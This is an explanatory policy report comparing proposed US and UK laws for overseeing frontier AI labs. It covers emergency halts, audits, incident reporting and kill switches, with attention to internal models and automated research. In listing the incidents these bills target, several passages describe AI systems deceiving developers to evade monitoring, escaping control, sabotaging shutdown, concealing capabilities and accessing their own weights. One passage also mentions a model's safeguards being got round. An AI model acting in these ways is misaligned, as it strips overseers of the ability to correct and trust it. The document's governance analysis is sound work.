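Before using the model for anything except training and evaluation, the developer would also have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not have gone ahead. These duties would have covered use inside the company, and they did not depend on an undefined word such as SB 53's "extensively".

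SB 1047 would have let developers begin training without the state's permission, so it was not a licensing law. The state attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules and asked a court to stop them. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved regulations on which models the law covered and how auditors should work, but it would not have inspected labs or ordered halts itself. In his veto message, Governor Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost without considering whether companies used them in high-risk settings. He warned that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

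### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, takes a more limited approach. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. On request, they would have to give the department a model's code, weights and training data, along with details of how they built it. The department would run classified tests, look for signs of scheming or loss of control, and employ skilled attackers to try to defeat the model's safeguards.

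The bill would let officials demand access to an unreleased model and punish a refusal. A developer that refused to take part in the programme or to hand over material would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day, even if it never released the model. The definition of a developer includes a company "taking steps to initiate a training run". The bill's one outright ban is on deployment, which it defines as giving access to anyone outside the developer's custody. A developer could not deploy a model unless it had joined the programme and supplied what the department asked for.

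They could not stop the lab from training the model or using it internally. They also could not block a release over bad test results, since a developer has to take part in the tests but does not have to pass them. The bill may not cover some internal models, because it applies to systems that a company develops "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". A lab could argue that this excludes a model meant only for its own staff, though the argument would be weaker if the staff used that model to build products for sale.

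The energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight to Congress within 360 days of the bill becoming law. The plan would have to cover licensing requirements and continuous monitoring of computing hardware. The programme would also develop options for managing superintelligence, including possible nationalisation. The bill therefore leaves the senators' 2023 licensing idea for Congress to consider after the tests have produced evidence. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

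The two senators were still promoting their 2025 bill a year later. In a September 2026 letter asking for a vote on it, they wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, seems to have taken up part of the plan in her draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* dates to March 2026. Its table of contents, published by her office, lists an "Advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program" and an obligation to participate, under nearly the same headings as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

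### Calls for stronger powers

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called on 9 September 2026 for a new federal agency similar to those for nuclear energy and aviation. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal article syndicated in the Hindustan Times, reports that he also supported "kill switches" for AI systems that behave dangerously.

Khanna's comparison suggests a regulator that would act well before release. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires even an experimental aircraft to have a certificate before it flies, and it can ground aircraft it considers unsafe. An AI agency with similar powers could require approval before staff used a new model, but the comparison does not settle whether training would also need approval. Aviation also shows how much a regulator can depend on the companies it oversees. After two fatal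 crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the aircraft's flight-control software.

An order to stop achieves little if the company cannot carry it out, so a regulator would need both the legal power to order a shutdown and a kill switch, the technical means of shutting a model down. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require developers to maintain the technical means, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

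On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for binding federal standards (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories include groups as different as Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. They want the government, not the companies, to set safety standards, and they call for mandatory independent audits. They also ask for more examination of models before deployment, "both internally and externally", which would bring in outside evaluators before a lab's own staff began using a model. The signatories do not name an agency or ask for a power to halt development. They also do not say what should happen if a model fails an evaluation and the lab wants to use it anyway.

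In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identifies ten gaps in the UK's safeguards, including weak controls on training and internal use and a lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment. AISI tests models by agreement with their developers and has no power to regulate them. The committee therefore recommends a separate regulator that could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services whose risks a company cannot control.

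According to the Society for Computers & Law, the committee would have ministers decide how much risk society should accept, AISI supply the technical evidence, and the regulator enforce the limits. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a model's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment, much as under the EU's Code.

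The regulator could not use these powers consistently until ministers had set the limits. The committee lists missing definitions of acceptable harm first among the ten gaps it identifies. It also acknowledges that companies in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. A British regulator might keep a model out of the UK market but struggle to stop its training in California. An American regulator would have more direct authority over most frontier labs.

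The British government has not yet gone as far as the committee. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that he wanted human control of AI, openness from developers, independent oversight and protection against misuse. As WSOC-TV describes them, none of these aims would by itself give a regulator the power to halt training.

### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go beyond oversight and permanently ban companies from developing or deploying superintelligence, under a bill they announced plans for on 3 September 2026. In their press release, they also promised a temporary pause in advanced AI development. WLRN reports that they had not formally introduced the bill by mid-September.

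A regulator can allow one project and stop another based on the evidence, whereas the ban on superintelligence would apply however safe a company believed its system to be. The ban's scope would therefore depend largely on how superintelligence is defined. The sponsors' summary covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" and systems capable of dominating humans, for example by overthrowing the US government. The U.S. Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal defines it more narrowly, as a system that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people in most fields, and potentially change itself in ways that could escape human control.

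Enforcing the ban would still require inspectors to examine training inside the labs and stop a prohibited system before its developer finished building it. They would therefore also have to predict what a training run would produce.

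## The case for mandatory reporting and audits, with a halt only in emergencies

Even the lab that runs a training run has difficulty predicting what it will produce. Some legislators, companies and advocates therefore want the government to find out what labs are doing before deciding what to restrict. Under their proposals, a lab would have to report on its internal models and let outsiders check its safety work, but it would not need permission to train a model or let its staff use one. The government could stop the work only on evidence of a serious and imminent danger.

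Supporters doubt that anyone could write good approval rules today. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes private verification of AI, argues that the technology is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June because its main requirements, such as evaluations for severe risks, rely on methods that do not yet exist. Without a reliable test, an office that had to approve each training run would be guessing, and could block useful work or give official backing to dangerous work. Immature methods weaken audits as well, but an auditor can report that the evidence is unclear without having to decide whether a lab may proceed.

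Mandatory reports would also give officials some of the knowledge a stricter regulator would need. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives the example of automated AI research. Experts disagree about whether it will lead to runaway acceleration or stall, and the evidence comes from internal deployments that labs have reasons to keep private. If every lab reported the same metrics each quarter, officials could track the trend before trying to limit it.

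A power to halt models only in emergencies is also harder to abuse. A government that could stop any model for any reason might punish a critic or help a favoured company. ARI complains that the Trump administration already regularly blocks releases on unspecified criteria, and an export-control order in June led to a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models. A law that defined the danger, set deadlines and allowed an appeal would restrain officials as well as labs.

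Such a law might also be easier to pass. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, sees support for disclosure and outside auditing among both large developers and safety advocates.

### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

The most detailed of these proposals is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925 in the U.S. House of Representatives. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). One cosponsor, Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, had released a much broader draft with him in June. *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), a Los Angeles Times column, described the bill as the strongest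 set of federal rules for the industry so far.

The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier carries the duties of the one below it as well as its own.

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Report critical safety incidents; publish a report on each model it releases; obey emergency orders |
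| Large frontier developer | Over the past three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the past three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Retain a licensed verification organisation |

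The bill covers a company once it starts a training run, so a lab cannot avoid coverage by keeping its models to itself. But both upper tiers require revenue as well as spending. A company that raised $20 billion from investors, trained powerful models and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier unless an affiliate had sales. It would have no auditor and would not have to report on its internal use. This is an odd gap in a bill about internal models, since a company that sells nothing would do all its work in private.

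Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. That could become a problem if better methods let labs build dangerous models with less computing power. ARI would have its regulator review the computing threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually replace it with a definition based on what models can do.

### How the bill defines the danger

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from one incident, the same level of harm as in California's SB 53. The risk may come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. "Storage" covers weights that a thief might copy from a company server, and "use" covers work by the company's own staff, so the definition applies whether or not the developer releases the model.

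The incident must involve a model doing one of the following:

- giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or acting in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A separate definition sets the standard that labs must meet. A lab achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" when its precautions ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. If B is the expected benefit, p the chance of a catastrophe once the precautions are in place, and H the harm it would do, the test is roughly

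B > p × H

Suppose a lab expects a model to bring $100 billion in benefits, and an assessor puts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1%. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. A lab could therefore justify a more dangerous model by forecasting larger benefits. The bill does not specify whose benefits count, which would matter most for an internal research model, whose main benefit might be helping its owner build the next model.

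### Reports and verification

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint. Within 180 days of enactment, this official would set minimum requirements for the labs' safety frameworks. Each framework would have to explain how the company uses its risk assessments to decide whether to release a model and whether to use it internally. Large developers would also send the under secretary a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months.

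Incident reports would arrive faster. A developer would have 72 hours from the time it had good reason to believe that a critical safety incident had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

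The bill does not define "loss of control", but it sets no minimum harm for it, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the July break-in at Hugging Face. Worrying test results are not on the bill's list of reportable incidents, so the 72-hour deadline would not have applied in August, when OpenAI found that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the unreleased Astra.

The bill provides for two kinds of outside check. An annual auditor would examine whether a large developer follows its own framework. For a very large developer, an independent verification organisation, a private assessor with a licence from the under secretary, would also judge whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. The bill applies this second check expressly to internal use. It would work in a cycle:

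1. The verifier examines unredacted records, systems and staff, and reports to the lab and the under secretary at the same time, at least every six months.
2. The lab has 14 days to explain to the verifier how it will carry out any recommended changes.
3. The verifier has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the lab's response is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the lab sends the under secretary the main findings and the verifier's opinion.

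If a verifier concludes that new capabilities or other changes undermine an earlier finding, it must send a supplemental report within seven days. The under secretary can also require an extra assessment at any time. In the Astra case, a verifier could have told the government about the August result well before the next quarterly summary.

The lab must respond to a recommendation, but the bill does not clearly require it to make the change. The under secretary's regulations could specify when corrective action is mandatory. A lab might also have no verifier for a year and a half after the bill became law, because the licensing rules may take 180 days and companies have a year to hire a verifier once the under secretary licenses the first one with room for clients.

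### The emergency power

Only the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary would have to consult the under secretary but could overrule the advice. An order could cover only part of the work. For example, it could bar a model from changing training code but let safety staff continue to study the model.

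Before issuing a provisional order, the secretary must give the lab notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent to wait. The order takes effect as soon as the lab receives it. The lab then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days.

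To extend the halt, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings. The order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it on fresh findings. The lab can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. No court can review the provisional order before the final order is issued, except on constitutional grounds. A lab could therefore lose up to 45 days of work before any judge weighed the evidence.

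Several clauses would make an order hard to evade. Unless the secretary decides otherwise, it would also cover altered versions of the model and any later model that the lab trains largely on the original model's outputs. Breaking an order could cost a company up to $10 million a day, and individuals who wilfully broke it could face 10 years in prison. Penalties for reporting or verification failures would be lower, at up to $1 million a day for most violations and $10,000 a day for failing to register.

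The bill would also bar every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official who gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign nationals, might still be able to act under another law.

### Trahan's revision

Trahan has since reworked the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her version would expand safety incident reporting requirements. The bill would also require labs to disclose and submit to audit any recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build new models with few people involved.

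A separate disclosure rule would fill a gap in the July text, which ties its reports on internal use to catastrophic risk. Under the July text, a lab that considered its automated research safe might tell officials little about how much it was doing. The separate rule would require the lab to report the automation whether or not it saw a danger. Trahan will still have to define how little human involvement there must be before research counts as automated. A lab whose staff approve every experiment without reading the code could claim that people remain closely involved.

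Her version would also override only weaker state laws, while the July text would block new state requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) had called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful overall because of its effect on state laws.

Trahan released a section-by-section summary on 19 November but had not released the bill text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead without him. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

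Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, with 56 Senate seats. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably attract the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. He thinks strong rules would have difficulty getting that many votes, but he sees some signs that mandatory incident reporting could.

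### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

Anthropic has shown members of Congress its own draft bill, Politico reported on 16 October. The bill is based on a framework the company published in June. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework covers developers of very large models if they have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Since spending alone is enough, a lab could not avoid coverage by selling nothing, as it could under the FRONTIER Act.

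Developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each company and its models. If they found an imminent risk of a listed kind, they would have to report it within 72 hours of completing their assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under that wording, an evaluator who noticed the danger halfway through an assessment might not have to report it until the work was finished. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours start when a verifier concludes that the danger exists.

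The main difference from the House bill is who orders a halt. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before a company had to stop. The danger would have to be foreseeable and near, meet the same test of 50 casualties or $1 billion, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* adds that no other department or official could order a company to stop releasing a model.

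The draft's reach inside a lab is less clear. Press accounts describe a power to block a model's "release or use", which could include use by staff but does not obviously include training. An Anthropic spokesperson described it as a power to "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went much further on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes his outline for legislation, which would require a risk assessment before a company trained an advanced model or deployed it internally. Independent testers would examine models, other evaluators would work inside the labs, and the government could block a model it judged unsafe. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models. Amodei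 suggested that a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.

A waiting period would restrict internal use without requiring proof of an emergency. It would give auditors time to examine a model before the lab used it to help develop the next one. Amodei still opposes a full pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, replied that people must outlaw AI too powerful for them to control.

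OpenAI supports federal rules as well. Its June blueprint includes evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports, outside audits and conditions on government purchasing. In September the company called for mandatory national regulation, Reuters reported. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the blueprint lists duties without explaining what must be in place before each one can work. For example, an auditor cannot compare two labs' reports until somebody has developed a common measure. The institute's list of the blueprint's most important requirements does not include a power to halt development, so it does not show how far OpenAI would accept one.

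### Filings on automated research

ARI deals most directly with the use of AI to build better AI. Its blueprint covers developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. It defines deployment to include internal use, so the duties on safety standards and inspections also apply to models that developers use only internally.

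Each company would file confidential figures every quarter on how far it had automated its research. It would have four business days to report any material change between filings. American public companies already report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in a similar way, with quarterly accounts and prompt notices of major events.

The filings would rely mainly on figures that an auditor could check. One is the share of computing power that AI systems use for autonomous work in each category of research. Another is the share of their output that a person inspects. Suppose a lab's agents make 1,000 changes to its research software each day and staff inspect 200 of them. If the agents later make 20,000 a day and staff still inspect 200, the inspection rate has fallen from 20% to 1%. Officials would see human oversight shrinking before anything had gone wrong.

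A company would also have to report whether its human review meets a fixed test of meaningful oversight. The test requires that staff have enough time and information to check AI output and can intervene before it enters the company's wider research. ARI would not penalise a company for a truthful disclosure alone, because labs might otherwise hide bad news, but false statements and missing records would bring penalties.

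Government examiners would do the checking at first because, ARI argues, no healthy market in private verification exists today. ARI models this continuous supervision on the Federal Reserve's oversight of the largest banks. If a market develops, private verifiers could gradually take over much of the work of checking whether companies follow their frameworks. The government would always decide whether those frameworks were adequate, whereas the FRONTIER Act has a private verifier make that judgement first.

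Senior officials could halt development, internal deployment or release in an emergency, but their order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The court could grant the extension only if it had substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The three most detailed proposals differ in how they balance speed against judicial control.

| | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic draft | ARI blueprint |
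|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the labs | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | Registered private evaluators | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by accredited verifiers |
| Who orders a halt | Commerce secretary | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Senior officials named in the law |
| When a judge can first weigh the evidence | After a final order, which may come up to 45 days into the halt | Before the halt begins | When officials seek to extend the halt beyond 72 hours |

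### Two other House bills

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a bipartisan bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations. Jacobs said it would include a targeted emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

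The sponsors did not specify in their announcement whether these duties would cover models that only a lab's own staff use. Maloy spoke of companies showing that they have done their homework before their systems "go into wide use", which suggests a check around release, but Jacobs complained about models that break out of test environments, a danger that arises before release. The sponsors were still seeking advice on the bill's text.

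The AI Kill Switch Act shows how an emergency power can fail to cover internal models. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The break-in at Hugging Face began during a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied, even though its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach.

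### Auditors who depend on their clients

Critics doubt that a company will pay someone to find serious fault with it. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls it a conflict of interest for labs to pay their evaluators. Anthropic's draft allows such payments only if they do not depend on the results, and the FRONTIER Act sets the same condition for annual auditors. That would stop a lab from paying a bonus for a clean report, but the lab could still choose a more lenient auditor the next year, and every auditor would know this.

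The FRONTIER Act has a stronger safeguard against unreliable verifiers. An applicant must prove its independence from the AI industry to get a licence, and it can lose the licence if models it approved fail to meet the standard. Fathom believes this would make verifiers compete to be accurate, but it developed and championed this system of verification and has a stake in its success. The threat of losing a licence also depends on the government discovering the error, so a careless verifier might keep its licence for years if its clients were lucky.

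The bill makes verifiers immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model they assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct that leads to death or serious injury. Immunity may persuade cautious firms to enter a new market in which one mistake could otherwise bankrupt them. ARI would accept limited protection while government examiners do the main checking, but not once the public depends on private verifiers.

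It would also make verifiers less dependent on the labs they examine. Labs would pay into a fund that the regulator administers, and the regulator would limit the share of its income a verifier could earn from any one lab. Verifiers would also rotate. In the final phase, the government would choose a second verifier to examine the same risks, and a marked difference between the two verifiers' findings would prompt a review, which would discourage the verifier the lab had picked from being lenient.

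### Reports that nobody acts on

A regulator could collect hundreds of reports without changing anything. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, speaking months before Anthropic's draft became public, warned that the risks would remain without "robust interventions that actually change the incentives that companies face". The FRONTIER Act requires the under secretary to review every report that a developer files but not to respond, so an under secretary appointed by a hostile administration could read them all and take no action.

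Supporters can reply that the information would also reach other people. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and verifiers' findings, and could sue over violations. Labs would have to publish redacted versions of their audit and verification reports, and the under secretary would send Congress an annual summary of incidents. These readers could embarrass a company or sue it for breaking its reporting duties, but they could not order it to stop work on a model.

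ARI would give reports more direct consequences. A troubling report could lead to an inspection, stricter reporting duties or a tougher standard in the next round of rules. Safety standards could not fall below the level already set. This approach works only if the regulator has enough skilled staff to notice problems in the reports.

### A halt that comes too late

The most serious doubt about an emergency power is whether anyone could use it in time. A model that is quietly corrupting its successor gives no clear sign of it, and an order to the lab would not affect a stolen copy of the model's weights. Automated research might also become dangerous through a long series of small improvements, none of which looks like an emergency. Baker Botts notes that none of the recently disclosed AI incidents caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Officials who waited for harm on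 that scale would not have intervened in any of them.

Some supporters accept much of this criticism. Fathom welcomed the FRONTIER Act but asked Congress for more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. ARI would require each lab to write the conditions for stopping into its safety framework. If the lab and its examiners disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work would halt until they resolved the dispute. This would give the regulator considerable power over development even when there is no emergency, and a cautious examiner could hold up a project by continuing to disagree.

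The FRONTIER Act may allow earlier action than the term "imminent catastrophic risk" suggests. The bill defines the term as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a material chance of mass harm. Read literally, the chance must be present, but the harm could be months away. On that reading, the commerce secretary could have considered an order in August 2026, when OpenAI was still assessing how dangerous Astra might be. A court might instead give "imminent" its everyday meaning and expect evidence that disaster was close.

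The literal reading makes a late halt less likely but gives the secretary far more discretion to stop a rival or a critic of the government. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by specifying how soon the harm must be expected and how strong the evidence must be.

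## The case for acting only at release, or for creating no new authority

Some people who want binding AI rules would still leave a lab's internal work alone. They would have the government review the most powerful models, and let it block dangerous ones, only when a lab is about to offer them to outsiders. Others think the government needs no new power over AI companies. Both positions leave training and internal use largely to the labs, but they differ over release. Mandatory review would stop a lab from selling a model that failed, whereas without it the lab could sell the model and face any consequences later.

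### Why a law might start at release

A release is an easy event to build a law around because it has a date, the company usually announces it, and officials can confirm it without an on-site inspection. Internal use starts gradually, so it is hard to tell when it becomes "extensive" under California's SB 53.

Release also changes who can misuse a model. A lab knows who its employees are and can dismiss them, whereas a public launch may give millions of strangers access, a few of whom will want help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Acting only at release also leaves labs free to do research. Engineers often train a version, find that it does not work and abandon it, and a rule that covered every version would require them to file paperwork for these too.

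In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) points out that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. The comparison supports mandatory checks better than it supports waiting for release, because regulators also oversee drug trials and research reactors, which may never lead to a sale. Cars are a better example of checks at release, but carmakers themselves certify that new vehicles meet federal safety standards.

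### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. Gottheimer is the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees the NSA. In June he had complained in *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that the voluntary testing in President Trump's executive order "lacks real teeth".

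The bill would make testing compulsory. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, it would work like this:

1. The Commerce Department writes regulations for the models the law covers, in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA.
2. Before releasing a covered model, or deploying one it has substantially modified, the developer gives the NSA access to it. The developer also supplies information about training, safety tests and deployment plans.
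3. The NSA has 30 days to examine whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. One extension of 30 days is possible.
4. The developer can generally deploy the model once it has carried out the NSA's recommendations. It can also go ahead if the government misses its deadline.

Gottheimer wants the government to do the testing because he thinks outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace it. He says the bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

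The deadline protects labs from an agency that stalls, but it also makes the review depend on the NSA's staffing. If four labs submitted models in the same month and the agency could examine only two in time, the other two could go on sale before their reviews were finished. OpenAI's June blueprint combines a similar deadline with a weaker review. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the Commerce Department's testing centre, then still called CAISI, would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it, and the developer could launch if the centre ran out of time. Gottheimer's bill, by contrast, would give the NSA's advice some force if it arrived on time.

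The bill aims to assess models before they reach users, so a lab could probably keep using a model internally throughout the review. Staff might have spent months before the review using it to write code and run experiments. The NSA would learn something about that period from the training information, but only afterwards. Dario Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days, which is about as long as the bill's longest review, but his would come before a lab used a new model to develop its successors.

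### Third Way's proposal

Before every frontier launch, Sexton would require an independent assessment of whether the model is safe to release. A model that failed could not go on sale, while one that passed would go first to trusted defenders of critical infrastructure. Any decision to block a model would have a time limit and, as far as possible, be reversible.

Sexton argues that the White House already has a veto over releases and uses it unpredictably. The June export-control order against Anthropic's Fable 5 came after another company found a way round the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government issued no such order against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similarly capable. It later lifted the restrictions on Anthropic without explaining what had made Fable 5 safe. Sexton thinks a review set out in law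 would be more predictable.

Either CAISI or licensed private verifiers could do the vetting, and Sexton sees drawbacks in both. CAISI could use classified information easily, but its budget is $15 million a year, and he thinks it needs at least $100 million. Government vetting could also be too slow, since labs release models every few months and an agency like the FDA can take years to act. A president could also put pressure on a government tester. Private verifiers would be better insulated from the White House, but they could become rubber stamps for the labs that pay them.

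Sexton also objects that the FRONTIER Act never requires anyone to decide before a launch whether to block the model. The commerce secretary may intervene if a danger is imminent, but the model goes on sale if the secretary does nothing. Third Way's plan would reverse this default.

He proposes running safety evaluations throughout development and after launch, not only at release. But he does not explain what an evaluator could do about alarming results from a model that the lab does not plan to release.

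### The Senate talks on a duty of care

In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz, both Republicans, were negotiating a bill with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The bill was based on a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. Reuters reported that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was meeting the duty and send government auditors to test its products. The senators were also debating how to involve federal courts if the government wanted to block a release. A company could challenge a block in court, but the senators had not settled how much power the government would have.

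The duty would apply only to developers of the most advanced models, who would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

A duty of care could reach internal use if Congress wrote it broadly enough. A court could judge whether it was reasonable to run an unreleased agent with its safeguards off, even if no customer ever used the agent. But the senators were discussing products and releases, and a lab could argue that a research model is neither. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable". The definition would matter most for internal work, where there is little established practice to compare a lab with.

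The talks had stalled by 29 September, when Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bill before the November election. The next month Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

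### The AI Kill Switch Act

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the government could order a shutdown only after a system had gone wrong. The bill would require companies to keep the technical means to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down completely. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would enforce this through the director of CISA. The bill has a cost test, an access test and a revenue test:

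- developing the system took computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices;
- the company makes the technology "available to a third party", for example through a hosted service;
- the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

A covered company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). It must also be one of four kinds:

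- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended behaviour kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

Only the second kind requires any damage, and its thresholds are much lower than the 50 casualties or $1 billion in the FRONTIER Act. DHS could therefore act on an early sign of trouble in a product on the market. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, it could order anything from the suspension of a few accounts to a full shutdown. The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If DHS did not reply within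 five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington. Penalties would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

Because of its limits on access and testing, the bill might not have applied to the July break-in at Hugging Face. DHS might be able to close part of this gap itself, since the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year. The department could try to add models that only a lab's staff use, though a lab would surely dispute whether an "update" can remove a condition that Congress wrote into the law. The department has no similar power over the definition of an incident, so the exclusion for structured testing would remain.

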